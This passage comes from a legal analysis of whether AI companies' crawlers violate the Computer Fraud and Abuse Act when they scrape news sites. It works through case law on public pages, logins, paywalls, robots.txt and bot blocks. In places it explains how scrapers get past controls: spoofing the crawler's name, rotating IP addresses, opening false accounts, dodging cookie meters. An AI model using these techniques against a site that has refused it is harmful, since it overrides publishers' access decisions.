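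hiQ had also broken the agreement through its contractors, whom it called "turkers". They logged in to LinkedIn to check by hand that hiQ had matched its customers' employees with the right profiles, and when LinkedIn caught them they opened accounts under false names. hiQ was responsible for this because it had told them to do so.

LinkedIn did not win outright on the scraping itself, because emails from 2014 suggested that some of its staff already suspected what hiQ was doing. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object by tolerating hiQ for so long. The emails also raised the question of whether LinkedIn had missed the two-year limit for its own CFAA claim. A publisher that has watched an AI company's crawler in its server logs for years can expect both arguments.

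No jury heard them, because the companies settled in December 2022. Under the consent judgment, hiQ owed LinkedIn $500,000 and had to delete the profile data and the software it had built to collect and analyse that data. It also accepted a permanent ban on automated copying from LinkedIn "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". The settlement therefore gave LinkedIn protection for public pages that the Ninth Circuit had thought the CFAA probably did not provide.

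In hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation* (2022), hiQ also accepted that LinkedIn had lost at least $5,000 in a year and that LinkedIn "may establish" liability under the CFAA on two grounds, hiQ's "data collection practices" and its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Liability for the fake accounts fits Berzon's opinion, since password-protected pages require permission. But "data collection practices" is vague enough to cover scraping public profiles, and liability for that would conflict with her opinion.

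Neither admission counts as precedent. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) notes that the parties agreed to these conclusions and the court did not reach them itself. hiQ also had little reason to fight over the wording because it had no business left. Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm that had represented hiQ, maintains that the end of the case changed nothing about access to public data, and notes that LinkedIn never asked for summary judgment on a CFAA claim of its own. The firm has an interest in that reading, but the documents support it.

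### Craigslist v. 3Taps

Nine years before the second hiQ ruling, a judge in the same federal trial court accepted much the same argument that LinkedIn later made. 3Taps copied classified advertisements from Craigslist, republished them on its own site and supplied them to other developers. Craigslist sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked 3Taps's IP addresses, but it alleged that 3Taps got round the block and kept copying.

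Judge Charles Breyer had already rejected the theory that 3Taps violated the CFAA by breaking Craigslist's terms of use, but he allowed the claim based on the letter and the block that 3Taps evaded. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Renewed Motion to Dismiss* (2013), he had also remarked that neither side had addressed the "threshold question" of whether the CFAA applies at all when the owner of a public website bars particular visitors. 3Taps asked for a chance to argue that the Act does not apply.

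Breyer decided in August 2013 that the Act could apply. Craigslist had given the public general permission to view its site, and he held that it could revoke that permission for individual visitors. 3Taps predicted terrible consequences for ordinary internet users. Breyer replied that trespass law already imposes criminal penalties on people who defy bans from physical premises, without such consequences. According to Computerworld's *Website owners can legally block some users, court rules*, the IP block mattered more to him than the letter because it sent the visitor a clear signal.

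The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which told the court that copying public data is not unauthorised access, objected that a company could now use a felony statute in a commercial dispute against anyone it disliked by sending a letter and blocking an IP address. It welcomed the requirement that a plaintiff show the defendant got past a technical measure, but doubted that an IP block was enough of one. The case ended without an appeals court deciding that question. In a 2015 settlement, 3Taps agreed to stop using Craigslist's data and to pay $1 million, which Craigslist would donate to EFF.

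Little of Breyer's ruling in 3Taps can survive in the Ninth Circuit after hiQ v. LinkedIn. In both cases the site was public, the owner sent a letter and put up technical blocks, and the scraper tried to get round them. Breyer treated the letter and blocks as revoking permission, but Berzon called them a ban and thought that a ban probably does not make access unauthorised. A trial judge in California would probably follow her, although the Ninth Circuit ruled only on a preliminary injunction and never formally overruled 3Taps. The 3Taps decision was also preliminary, since it only refused to dismiss a claim.

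*Van Buren* is less decisive. An IP block is a limit written in code, so the gate was arguably down for 3Taps while it stayed up for everyone else. Berzon answers that the Act protects a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as a login that every visitor faces. But the Supreme Court did not say that a gate has to stop everyone. A free article has no gate if a gate is a feature of the page, but if it depends on the particular visitor, a publisher that blocks an AI company's crawler has closed a gate against that company. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit could still take the second view, which would most help publishers that block bots on partly open sites.

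### Courts outside the Ninth Circuit

Troutman, a law firm, pointed in its commentary on hiQ to other appeals courts' broader readings of the Act, but some of those precedents no longer stand. Berzon listed the First Circuit's Explorica decision and an Eleventh Circuit decision about misuse of a government database among those that *Van Buren* overrode. The First Circuit's remark in Zefer, that a site owner can ban scrapers by saying so, rested on the same broad reading. A publisher in Boston could still quote that remark, but it would probably carry little weight.

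In New York, where publishers have filed most of their suits, the Second Circuit's *Valle* and *Cuomo* rulings do not decide whether scraping open pages breaches the Act. The judges in *Cuomo* treated the state website's check of users' details as a gate, and a free article has no such check. A publisher could still argue that it gave OpenAI no permission, relying on the court's own definition of authorisation. *hiQ* does not bind New York judges, but they would most likely rule similarly, given the rule of lenity and what the Supreme Court wrote about ordinary internet users.

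Scrapers can draw support from *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which Judge Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., wrote that most internet forums are open to all comers, quoting an older Supreme Court case about online speech. The Third Circuit's decision in *Eddings* helps publishers little here because it concerned a private mailbox. In Ryanair's suit against Booking.com, the Delaware trial judge treated a free account as enough of a barrier, which leaves pages that require no account unprotected.

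### The publishers' concession

Publishers have not asked the courts to go further than this, at least through their main trade body, the News/Media Alliance. It represents more than 2,200 American publishers, and its members account for nearly 90 per cent of the country's daily newspaper circulation. On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon in the Ninth Circuit appeal over Perplexity's shopping assistant. It asked the court to hold that an AI company violates the CFAA when it enters password-protected areas after the site owner has forbidden it to. It also accepted that if Perplexity had looked only at pages of Amazon's site that can be viewed without logging in, "that would not, in itself, violate the CFAA".

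The concession does not bind the Alliance's members, so a newspaper could still sue over free pages. The words "in itself" also leave some room for aggravating facts, such as a bot that misidentifies itself. But the Alliance's proposed rule on such bots covers only protected websites. It wanted the court to hold that a bot lacks authorisation if it misidentifies itself "at the point of access control", and an open page has no such point. Any AI company that a publisher sued over open pages would cite this brief.

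The Alliance had tactical reasons to give up this little-used claim. The court it was addressing already leaned against the claim because of hiQ, and Amazon's case did not depend on public pages. The Alliance also had reason to be careful because its own members scrape websites.

### Journalists and researchers who scrape

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had filed a brief on Perplexity's side three weeks earlier. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) is largely about reporters and academics, who use scrapers because nobody can check a platform with hundreds of millions of users by hand. When the federal government released more than 3.5 million documents about Jeffrey Epstein, journalists scraped them and searched them with AI tools. One researcher collected public payment records from Venmo to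 show how much they revealed about people's daily lives. The lawyers borrowed a comparison from an earlier ruling in the *Sandvig* litigation, in which Bates had likened scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

Their main objection was to the cease-and-desist letter. If a letter can make access unlawful, a company that expects an unflattering investigation can send one to the reporter and threaten a lawsuit and prosecution. Meta has already threatened legal action against New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on Facebook, and X has sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over scraping for its research. The ACLU also cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X.

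The lawyers also noticed a weakness in Amazon's position. Amazon agreed that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, but it still objected when Perplexity's tool viewed product listings for a logged-in customer, even though anyone can see those listings without an account. On Amazon's theory, whether the CFAA applied to the same public page would depend on whether the reader had signed in.

These arguments matter a great deal to a newspaper considering a CFAA claim over its free articles. If it persuaded a court that a letter to OpenAI is enough to make scraping a public page unauthorized, the companies it reports on could use similar letters to bar its own data journalists from scraping their public pages.

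The Alliance agreed that journalists have a First Amendment right to gather news, including by scraping publicly available information, and that officials and litigants had stretched computer-crime laws too far. In 2019 the city of Fullerton, California, sued local bloggers for opening files that it had mistakenly left publicly accessible. In 2023 police in Marion County, Kansas, raided a weekly newspaper under a computer-crime law after a source had sent it a screenshot of a businesswoman's driving record. The Alliance argued that a rule confined to areas behind a login or paywall would not restrict this kind of reporting.

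That answer is convincing for open pages. The Alliance is less convincing when it adds that Perplexity, unlike a reporter, wanted the information for commercial transactions. After *Van Buren*, the visitor's motive does not decide whether access is authorised, and the Alliance argued elsewhere in the same brief that an intruder's intent is irrelevant to the gates test. It therefore has to distinguish open pages from protected ones, whoever the visitor is. Many of the research projects that the ACLU described involved protected pages. The New York University team gave volunteers a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them when they were logged in, and the researchers in *Sandvig* wanted to create false profiles on hiring sites.

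## Content behind a login or a subscription

Newsday's hard paywall gives it a much better CFAA claim than any open site has, because the paywall blocks human readers without a subscription as well as bots. Judge Berzon accepted that the Act protects pages behind a login. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which reads the statute very narrowly, agrees that Congress meant to forbid breaking through a login.

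A developer can also log in with a working password that it borrowed from a reader, got by buying a subscription, or got by opening an account under an invented name. A court then has to decide whose permission counts and how a publisher can revoke it.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The leading case on these questions is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website where people could manage several social networks in one place. Its users gave it their Facebook passwords, and its software logged in as them and collected their data. In December 2008 it also ran a promotion that used their accounts to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked the IP address Power was using. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

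The court held that Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough until it received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. After that, Power was acting without authorisation, although the passwords still worked and the users still agreed. The court wrote that once the owner has revoked permission, "technological gamesmanship or the enlisting of a third party to aid in access" does not excuse liability.

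The court explained this with an analogy. A man borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which throws him out and bans him. The key does not entitle him to return, because he needs the bank's permission to enter the building as well as the friend's permission to open the box. A newspaper is in a stronger position than the bank because its subscribers do not own the articles they can read, whereas Facebook's users were at least sharing their own contacts and messages.

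Under the same opinion, breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Power was liable because it ignored a demand addressed to it.

The scraping lawyer Kieran McCarthy, in *Does the CFAA Help Airlines Control Their Distribution Channels*, thinks the court got *Power Ventures* wrong. He argues that Facebook could have suspended the accounts of users who shared their passwords, and that a company should not be able to invoke a criminal statute over password sharing to which everyone involved had agreed. He later wondered whether the decision was still good law, but it has survived so far. The trial judge in Amazon's suit against Perplexity relied on it in March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*. Ropes & Gray explains that the Ninth Circuit, when it vacated that judge's order, distinguished *Power Ventures* because that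 opinion had concentrated on authorisation and assumed access. Eric Goldman's blog, in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), noted that the panel did not overturn the older case, as some people had hoped it would.

### The second Nosal ruling

A week before *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit decided a second appeal by David Nosal, the former Korn/Ferry recruiter. Two of his colleagues had also left the firm, which cancelled their logins. They then used the password of Nosal's former assistant, who had stayed on at his request, to search the firm's database for his new business. A jury convicted Nosal as their accomplice.

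The court upheld the computer convictions by two votes to one. It gave "without authorization" its ordinary meaning, access without permission, and held that the assistant had no authority to give access to people whose own access the firm had revoked. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented. He saw the case as about password sharing and thought the majority had given no workable way to distinguish Nosal's associates from the millions of people who use a relative's login.

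On its facts, *Nosal* is an easier case than *Power Ventures*. Korn/Ferry had cancelled the two employees' passwords, so they could get in only by posing as someone else. Facebook never shut off its users' accounts. A judge who thinks that only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized could therefore accept the result in *Nosal* and still reject the one in *Power Ventures*.

### Ryanair v. Booking

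The court in Ryanair's suit against the owner of Booking.com, Kayak and other travel sites had to deal with the Supreme Court's gates test, which came five years after those two cases. Ryanair, an Irish airline, wants to sell its tickets itself, partly so that it can also sell baggage, insurance and hotels. The travel sites hired outside vendors to scrape its fares and buy tickets for their customers. Ryanair sent letters telling them to stop and ran a program called Shield, which tried to recognise and block bots. It sued in Delaware in September 2020, using the CFAA as a substitute for a contract claim. McCarthy points out that it could not use its website's terms there, because they require customers to sue in Ireland under Irish law.

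Anyone could look up flights on Ryanair's site, but reaching the payment page required a free myRyanair account. Customers could sign up with a working email address and a password, or use a login from Google, Facebook or PayPal. Ryanair refused email addresses from domains it had blacklisted because it linked them to travel agents.

In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking Holdings Inc* (2022), Judge William Bryson, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, let four of the five CFAA claims go ahead. He dismissed only the claim that the travel companies had meant to damage Ryanair's computers, remarking that a crashed website would have been no use to a scraper. He also set out a rule on authorisation that he kept for the rest of the case. Entering a site can be "without authorization" only if the site has some way of checking who is asking, such as a username and password. A letter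 can withdraw permission only if the site has such a check.

Bryson applied the rule to the evidence in *Ryanair DAC v. Booking Holdings Inc* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Ryanair argued that Shield was a gate around the whole site, since it gave every visitor a score and turned some away. Bryson disagreed because Shield let in everyone except the visitors it suspected, which he saw as banning people from a public place. He followed Berzon's analysis in *hiQ* because he found it convincing, although it did not bind him.

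Bryson reached the opposite conclusion about the account pages. The travel companies argued that a login anyone can have for free is no barrier, and that only a system like a company intranet, where the owner approves each user, requires authorisation. Bryson thought this too strict. He described pages behind a self-service account as "quasi-private" and held that the Act protects them too. He reasoned that requiring an account gives the owner some control over whom to admit, especially if the owner also verifies the email address. The blacklist of email domains therefore helped to enforce an authorisation requirement, whereas Shield's blacklist of IP addresses only banned some visitors from pages that were otherwise open.

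If other courts follow Bryson, a registration wall would protect a publisher nearly as well as a hard paywall. A newspaper could keep its articles free, ask for an email address, and refuse addresses belonging to AI companies.

Ryanair nevertheless lost its claim under subsection (a)(2), the provision a publisher would use. By 2024 it was clear that only the payment page was behind the login, and the only information on that page was what the customer had typed in, so the intruder could not "obtain" anything from Ryanair. A newspaper that requires a login may show its headlines publicly, but it keeps its articles behind the login, so its claim would not have this weakness. A jury found for Ryanair on its fraud claim, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2025) overturned the verdict because of the loss requirement.

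### Using someone else's login

A developer that has no account and uses a subscriber's password without the subscriber's knowledge has the weakest defence, because neither the publisher nor the account holder gave it permission. The publisher should not need to send a letter withdrawing permission first. In New York a publisher could also cite *Cuomo*, where the defendant's staff had likewise posed as other people. In 2015 a New York judge found that the journal publisher Elsevier was likely to succeed with a CFAA claim against Sci-Hub, a pirate library that used university logins to copy articles.

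The answer is less clear if a subscriber willingly lends the password. A subscription agreement may forbid sharing, but under *Power Ventures* a breach of terms alone does not violate the Act, and the decision suggests that a borrower may rely on the account holder's consent until the site's owner objects. The Third Circuit's *Durenleau* decision is even less favorable to publishers, since it found no violation where one employee had used another's password. A publisher would argue that both employees worked for the firm that owned the system, while an AI company is an outsider with no access of its own. Still, the decision would be a useful precedent for a developer's contractor who borrowed a password in Philadelphia or elsewhere in the Third Circuit.

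Once the publisher has written to the developer, *Power Ventures* and the second *Nosal* decision both favour the publisher, and the lender's consent no longer matters in the Ninth Circuit. (A reader who lets an AI agent log in on the reader's own computer is a different case, because the agent's maker may not have accessed anything.)

### Buying a subscription and copying in bulk

A developer with a few dozen paid subscriptions could copy a newspaper's whole archive. Until the publisher objects, this probably does not violate the CFAA, even if the terms clearly forbid it, because the publisher gave the developer a password that opens the articles. A rule against bulk downloading limits how subscribers may use access they already have, and the Supreme Court declined to make breaking that kind of limit a crime.

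The closest appellate ruling arose under state law. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), Rimini provided support to companies that used Oracle's software and were entitled to download files from Oracle's website. Rimini downloaded the files with automated tools, which the site's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer-access law (the CDAFA) or Nevada's equivalent, because Rimini had permission to take the files, even though Oracle had forbidden the method. An AI company that subscribes to a newspaper and uses a script to read it could make a similar argument.

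If the publisher then writes to the developer and withdraws all permission, the developer's existing accounts may no longer be authorised. Bryson dealt with nearly this situation in a footnote. He accepted that some accounts on myRyanair were authorised at first, because they had passed every check and their email addresses were not on the blacklist. After Ryanair's letters, he wrote, the travel companies had no authority to create or use any account, because Ryanair could revoke permission for all of them. He cited Orin Kerr, who does not think the Act forbids getting round an IP block but treats getting round a ban on an account differently. An owner that requires accounts decides individually whom to admit, so a ban on the account may amount to a complete ban on the person.

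The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised this part of the ruling in its appeal brief. It argued that a person who enters a valid username and password is like a visitor whom a gatekeeper lets through, while a hacker picks the lock or uses a battering ram. The gate is up for the person with valid credentials, EFF said, and a letter that says otherwise does not lower it. The brief accepted that an owner may disable an account, but complained that Ryanair had sent a letter while leaving the usernames and passwords working. It also warned that a company could put a password on its site, give the password to everybody, and then write to anyone it disliked, and so turn its commercial preferences into criminal law.

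That last argument is strong against Ryanair but weaker against a newspaper. Ryanair's login was free and kept out almost nobody. A hard paywall keeps out most people who visit the site, and a newspaper has an obvious reason for it besides excluding a rival, which is to sell its articles.

The argument about disabling accounts is better, because cancelling a subscription is easy and clear. But it works only if the website owner knows which account to cancel. A developer's contractors can subscribe with private email addresses and personal cards, and Ryanair told the court that it could not reliably identify its visitors because they masked their IP addresses. In that situation, a letter to the developer may be the only way to revoke permission. The gatekeeper comparison would also cover stolen passwords, since a computer accepts them as readily as any others. The people in the brief's examples,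 such as a wife paying her husband's bill, all use passwords with the account holder's permission. The argument therefore still depends on permission, and it needs a reason why the customer's permission should count and the website owner's should not.

A publisher would therefore probably win this argument in the Ninth Circuit and before a judge who agreed with Bryson. The outcome in the Third Circuit is uncertain, because *Eddings* favours the publisher and *Durenleau* favours the developer. Neither *Valle* nor *Cuomo* decides the point in New York, and the rule of lenity would help the developer there.

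The Third Circuit could settle the matter in Ryanair's appeal, No. 25-1374. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com*, 2025), Ryanair appealed only the ruling on losses, but Booking.com asked the court to rule in its favour on the alternative ground that it never violated the Act. The judges could agree with Bryson about the losses without ruling on authorisation. No decision had been found by early December 2026.

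Even under a favourable ruling, revocation would work only from the day of the letter, so a developer that had already downloaded the archive could keep its copies without violating the CFAA. The letter also has to end all access. One that only prohibits bots restricts the method of access, as Oracle's terms did, and leaves the subscriber authorised to use the site. A publisher that sends a letter but charges the developer for the next month gives the developer a strong argument that the subscription is still running, so the publisher would do well to close every account it can find and refund the balance.

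### Accounts in false names

Scrapers that used false accounts have fared poorly under the CFAA. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), as Bryson recounts, a California trial court ruled without a trial that BrandTotal had violated the CFAA by buying or creating Facebook accounts to reach password-protected pages. hiQ conceded in its settlement with LinkedIn that its contractors' fake accounts could support liability. Bryson reasoned that an imperfect check is still a check. If a visitor gets past email verification by lying, he wrote, that may just show that it obtained unauthorised access by "dissembling regarding its identity".

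Using a false name should not be enough on its own to violate the Act. The ruling on invented profiles in *Sandvig* and the Supreme Court's remark about pseudonyms on Facebook both support this view. The Reporters Committee told the Third Circuit that data journalists rely on test accounts, so newspapers have their own reason to want such accounts protected.

These rulings are consistent if the question is whether the lie got the developer access it would otherwise have been refused. When a newspaper sells subscriptions to anyone with a valid card, a developer that pays under a false name could have subscribed just as easily under its real one. But if the newspaper has told the developer to stay out, or refuses registrations from its email addresses, the false name gets the developer past that refusal. The publisher's strongest case therefore combines a false identity with an earlier refusal.

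If the scraper lied, the plaintiff can also sue under subsection (a)(4), the fraud provision that EF used against Explorica. It must show that the defendant knowingly entered without authorisation, or exceeded its access, with intent to defraud, and obtained something of value by doing so. Bryson let this claim survive in 2022 on allegations that the travel companies or their vendors had lied about email addresses and hidden their IP addresses. According to McCarthy's *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, Bryson let a jury decide in 2024 whether fake accounts and false details in the ticketing process amounted to fraud.

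The pleading rules may make it harder for publishers to bring a claim under (a)(4). Someone who alleges fraud in a federal court normally has to say who lied, when, where and how. Courts disagree about whether that rule applies to (a)(4), and Bryson called the law "a mess". He did not have to decide, because Ryanair had described the scheme in enough detail to satisfy the rule. He also accepted that only the defendants would know exactly how they had produced the false addresses, and that Ryanair could learn this through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A newspaper that suspects a developer of using false accounts, but can't yet identify any of them, could cite that passage.

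### What a letter proves

A letter that ends a developer's permission is also evidence of intent. The CFAA punishes intentional access without authorisation, and a company with a working password can plausibly say it thought it had permission. In *Power Ventures*, the judges thought the record clearly showed that Power knew it had lost its permission and continued anyway. They gave the IP block much less weight, because a blocked visitor gets no explanation and might think somebody else sharing the address had caused the block. Getting round a block would therefore not be enough by itself.

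Ryanair's trial lawyers wrote on JD Supra that notice letters remain an important part of a CFAA claim over protected pages. EFF asks whether an email containing the site's terms, or a registered letter, would make access criminal if a pop-up notice does not. Formality seems less important than whether the message reached the company and clearly told it to stay out. A line in the terms of service meets neither condition, because a subscriber clicks past it and it usually restricts use without ending access.

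The letter also has to reach the right company. The travel sites received Ryanair's letters, but vendors did most of the scraping and logging in. In deciding the authorisation question, Bryson assumed that the vendors' acts counted as the travel sites' own, and left that issue for trial. A publisher that writes only to OpenAI would have the same problem if a contractor held the subscription. The contractor could say that nobody had withdrawn its permission, and OpenAI could say that it had never logged in. The publisher could make both answers harder to believe by writing to every company it suspects and demanding that each pass the message to its suppliers.

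## Metered paywalls, robots.txt and blocks on bots

Most news sites let people without an account read some articles, allow search engines, and use both requests and technical blocks to keep AI crawlers out. Judges have said a lot about public pages and logins, but much less about sites like these.

Suppose a fictional newspaper, the Millbrook Courier, publishes a long investigation into the collapse of a footbridge, and an AI developer sends its crawler, GleanBot, to copy it. The Courier could use any of six measures against the crawler. The last column of the table applies the gates test from *Van Buren*.

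| Measure | What it does | Does it stop the request? | Does it look like a closed gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Lists the crawlers that the Courier wants to stay away | No, it is only a request | No |
| Block on the crawler's name | The server refuses requests that carry the name GleanBot | Yes, until the crawler sends another name | Doubtful, since the same page opens for any other name |
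| Block on the network address | The server refuses requests from the developer's addresses | Yes, until the crawler uses another address | Disputed: a trial judge thought so in 2013, but later rulings mostly point the other way |
| CAPTCHA | Visitors must solve a puzzle that software should find hard | Yes, unless the software solves it | Unclear: everyone faces it, but it does not check who they are |
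| Free-article meter | Counts the articles a browser has opened and then asks for payment | Yes, but only for a browser that keeps the count | Probably not, if the count is stored in the browser |
| Full text sent, then hidden | The server sends the whole article and a script covers it for non-subscribers | No, the crawler already has the text | Almost certainly not |

The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these measures. *Power Ventures*, *hiQ* and *Ryanair* all involved blocks on scrapers, but none of the decisions depended on a CAPTCHA, a meter or hidden text. How the gates test applies to those three measures appears to be an open question, as does the legal effect of evading a block on a crawler's name.

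### A request in robots.txt

GleanBot can begin by reading the Courier's robots.txt file, which disallows crawling of the whole site. If the developer has programmed the crawler to obey the file, it stops there. Otherwise it requests the article and the server sends it. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that lawyers regard the file as a "keep off grass sign" with no legal effect. In a case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, a New York judge has held that the file does not control access for the purposes of copyright law's anti-circumvention rule.

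A publisher could still rely on the footnote in *Van Buren* that left open whether a policy, without a technical barrier, can make access unauthorized. For that argument, robots.txt has one advantage over terms of service: crawlers conventionally read the file first, so an operator cannot easily claim that the publisher hid the rule. But robots.txt shares a weakness with terms of service, because the server sends the article anyway.

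In *Healthcare Advocates, Inc. v. Harding, Earley, Follmer & Frailey* (2007), Judge Robert Kelly ruled on a CFAA claim about a robots.txt file that had failed to work. Healthcare Advocates had sued a competitor, and in July 2003 the competitor's lawyers looked up old versions of Healthcare Advocates' website in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages. Healthcare Advocates had added a robots.txt file to its site only days earlier. The Archive's practice was to respond to such a file by hiding the pages it had already saved, but its servers were malfunctioning and gave the lawyers many of those pages. Healthcare Advocates called the lawyers' access hacking.

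Kelly ruled for the lawyers without a trial. They had used an ordinary browser in the usual way, and the experts on both sides agreed that they had not hacked anything. Sometimes, when the Wayback Machine returned a message that the site owner had blocked a page, one of the firm's employees clicked on a link in the message and went on to pages that did open. Healthcare Advocates argued that the firm must have known it had no permission. Kelly wrote that "getting lucky is not equivalent to exceeding authorized access", and thought the owner's wishes were irrelevant because the servers had supplied the pages.

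This trial ruling came 14 years before *Van Buren*, but its reasoning fits the gates test and favours GleanBot. The Archive had software that enforced the robots.txt file on most days, and Kelly found no violation on the days when it failed. The Courier's server has no such software. Kelly accepted, under copyright's anti-circumvention rule, that a working file controlled access to the archived pages, but he warned that this did not make every robots.txt file an access control. He also distinguished the lawyers from a scraper that had agreed not to scrape, and cited the First Circuit's remark in *Zefer*, but both exceptions depend on the older, broad reading of the Act.

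One part of the opinion helps publishers. The lawyers had accessed the Archive's computers, not those of Healthcare Advocates, but Kelly held that the company could still sue if unlawful access to anyone's protected computer had harmed it. He also accepted that it had lost $5,000, mostly in time its president said he had spent investigating.

AI companies often do not follow robots.txt. TollBit, which monitors bots and helps publishers charge AI companies for content, publishes regular counts. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier rate. Digiday reports that the figure reached 30 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT.

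PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) gives a different measure for the first half of 2026. About 15 per cent of the page fetchers TollBit identified (bots that load a page when a user asks a question) reached pages that European sites had told them to avoid. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named it. The two sets of figures measure different things in different places, so the lower number does not show that compliance improved.

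TollBit, which sells tools for dealing with bots, counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator has said that its bot may not follow robots.txt. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. It removed its commitment to follow the file for that bot in December 2025. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. Announcing that a bot may ignore robots.txt makes it harder for a company to say that it missed a publisher's request in the file, but that matters under the CFAA only if such a request could withdraw permission.

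News publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School cited by PPC Land.

### Blocks on a name or an address

The Courier can instead set its server to refuse any request that carries the name GleanBot. If the developer then identifies its crawler as an ordinary copy of Chrome, the server will send the article. This refusal by code resembles a closed gate, but it applied only to a name and left the article open to everyone else.

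Federal prosecutors charged Andrew Auernheimer under the CFAA after he helped design a program that guessed the addresses of AT&T web pages and collected information from more than 100,000 of them. The Third Circuit overturned his conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. It did not decide whether collecting the information this way was unauthorised access.

Orin Kerr, who had defended Lori Drew in the MySpace case and so was not a neutral observer, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that courts should treat such measures as "speed bumps". In his view the web is open by default, and access becomes unauthorised only when someone gets past an authentication requirement, such as a password, that limits entry to particular people. Kerr had earlier proposed a looser test, which asked whether the visitor had got round a restriction written in code,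 but he gave it up because it was too hard to tell when that had happened. The Courier's block on GleanBot illustrates the difficulty.

If the Courier recognizes the developer despite the new name, it can refuse all requests from the developer's network addresses. The developer can use other addresses or send its requests through a proxy server, as 3Taps did to get around Craigslist's block, according to Project DISCO. Judge Breyer called that block "a real barrier", but Kerr thinks he was wrong. People's addresses change when they move from home to work or restart a modem, and Kerr compares getting around a block to bending your neck to see past someone who is in the way. He writes that publishing a website to the world but forbidding one visitor to look is like publishing a newspaper but forbidding one person to read it.

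Later rulings have mostly reached Kerr's conclusion on this point, though not always for his reasons. *Power Ventures* gave an IP address block little weight, and both *hiQ* and Judge Bryson's 2024 ruling in *Ryanair* treated such blocks as mere bans from a public place. The Courier might still use a block, together with a letter, as evidence that a developer knew it was unwelcome in a subscriber area. For a free article, the block would probably not be enough.

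### CAPTCHAs and meters

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a distorted word to copy out, that people should find easy and software should find hard. Kerr concluded that using software to get past one is not in itself a trespass, though he called it a close case. The question had come up in a New Jersey prosecution, *United States v. Lowson* (2010). He reasoned that a CAPTCHA, like a password prompt, requires the visitor to enter a code, but shows everyone the code. He added that a bot's request ultimately comes from a person, who could have solved the puzzle by hand.

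The Courier has a better argument about the CAPTCHA than about IP addresses. A CAPTCHA for every visitor is one of the "generally applicable" rules that the court in *hiQ* said the Act protects, whereas a block on one company is not. Unlike Ryanair's Shield, the CAPTCHA also keeps all visitors out until they solve it.

But the Ninth Circuit's examples of such rules, quoted in CircleID's *What is a Security Mechanism?* (2019), were username and password requirements. Bryson likewise required some way of checking who the visitor is. A CAPTCHA tests only whether the visitor is a person, and an employee of the AI company could pass it honestly. A judge who follows Kerr or Bryson would therefore probably not count it as a gate, though one who focuses on whether the code keeps a visitor out might.

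Kerr doubted that his rule would hurt businesses. They can sue visitors for breach of contract, he wrote, and no sensible company depends on having its customers jailed. That argument is less persuasive when an AI company copies a whole site without agreeing to any terms.

Meters are more common on news sites. The New York Times introduced its meter in 2011, at first with 20 free articles a month. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, articles opened from a search engine or a social-media link did not count toward the limit, and readers could bypass the meter altogether by tampering with their cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser.

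Suppose the Courier allows five free articles and keeps the count in a cookie. GleanBot does not keep cookies, so every visit looks like its first and it can copy the footbridge article and the rest of the archive without reaching the limit. This can happen even if the developer did not intend to get around the meter. Common Crawl's crawler also works without cookies. When Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, asked Common Crawl's discussion group about subscription sites, Greg Lindahl replied that the crawler never logs in and never sends cookies.

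Kerr thought that a reader who clears cookies to get past the Times's meter is still authorised, because browsers let users delete cookies whenever they like and the meter only makes reading a particular story more of a nuisance. The Courier could answer that its meter is written in code and applies to everybody, so it is a generally applicable rule. This argument has a serious weakness, because the Courier lets any stranger open any article, as long as it is among that browser's first five. The meter therefore limits how much a visitor may read but doesn't close any article to someone who has just arrived.

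The result could change if the Courier counted articles by registered account, because the login would then be the gate. A developer that opened hundreds of accounts to collect five articles through each would be in much the same position as the scrapers that used false accounts. If the Courier counted by network address, a developer that switched addresses could rely on the rulings about address blocks.

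### Text the server has already sent

With some paywalls, the server sends the complete article to every visitor, often so that search engines can index it, and a script in the page then hides the text from people who have not subscribed. GleanBot does not run scripts, so it saves the complete article.

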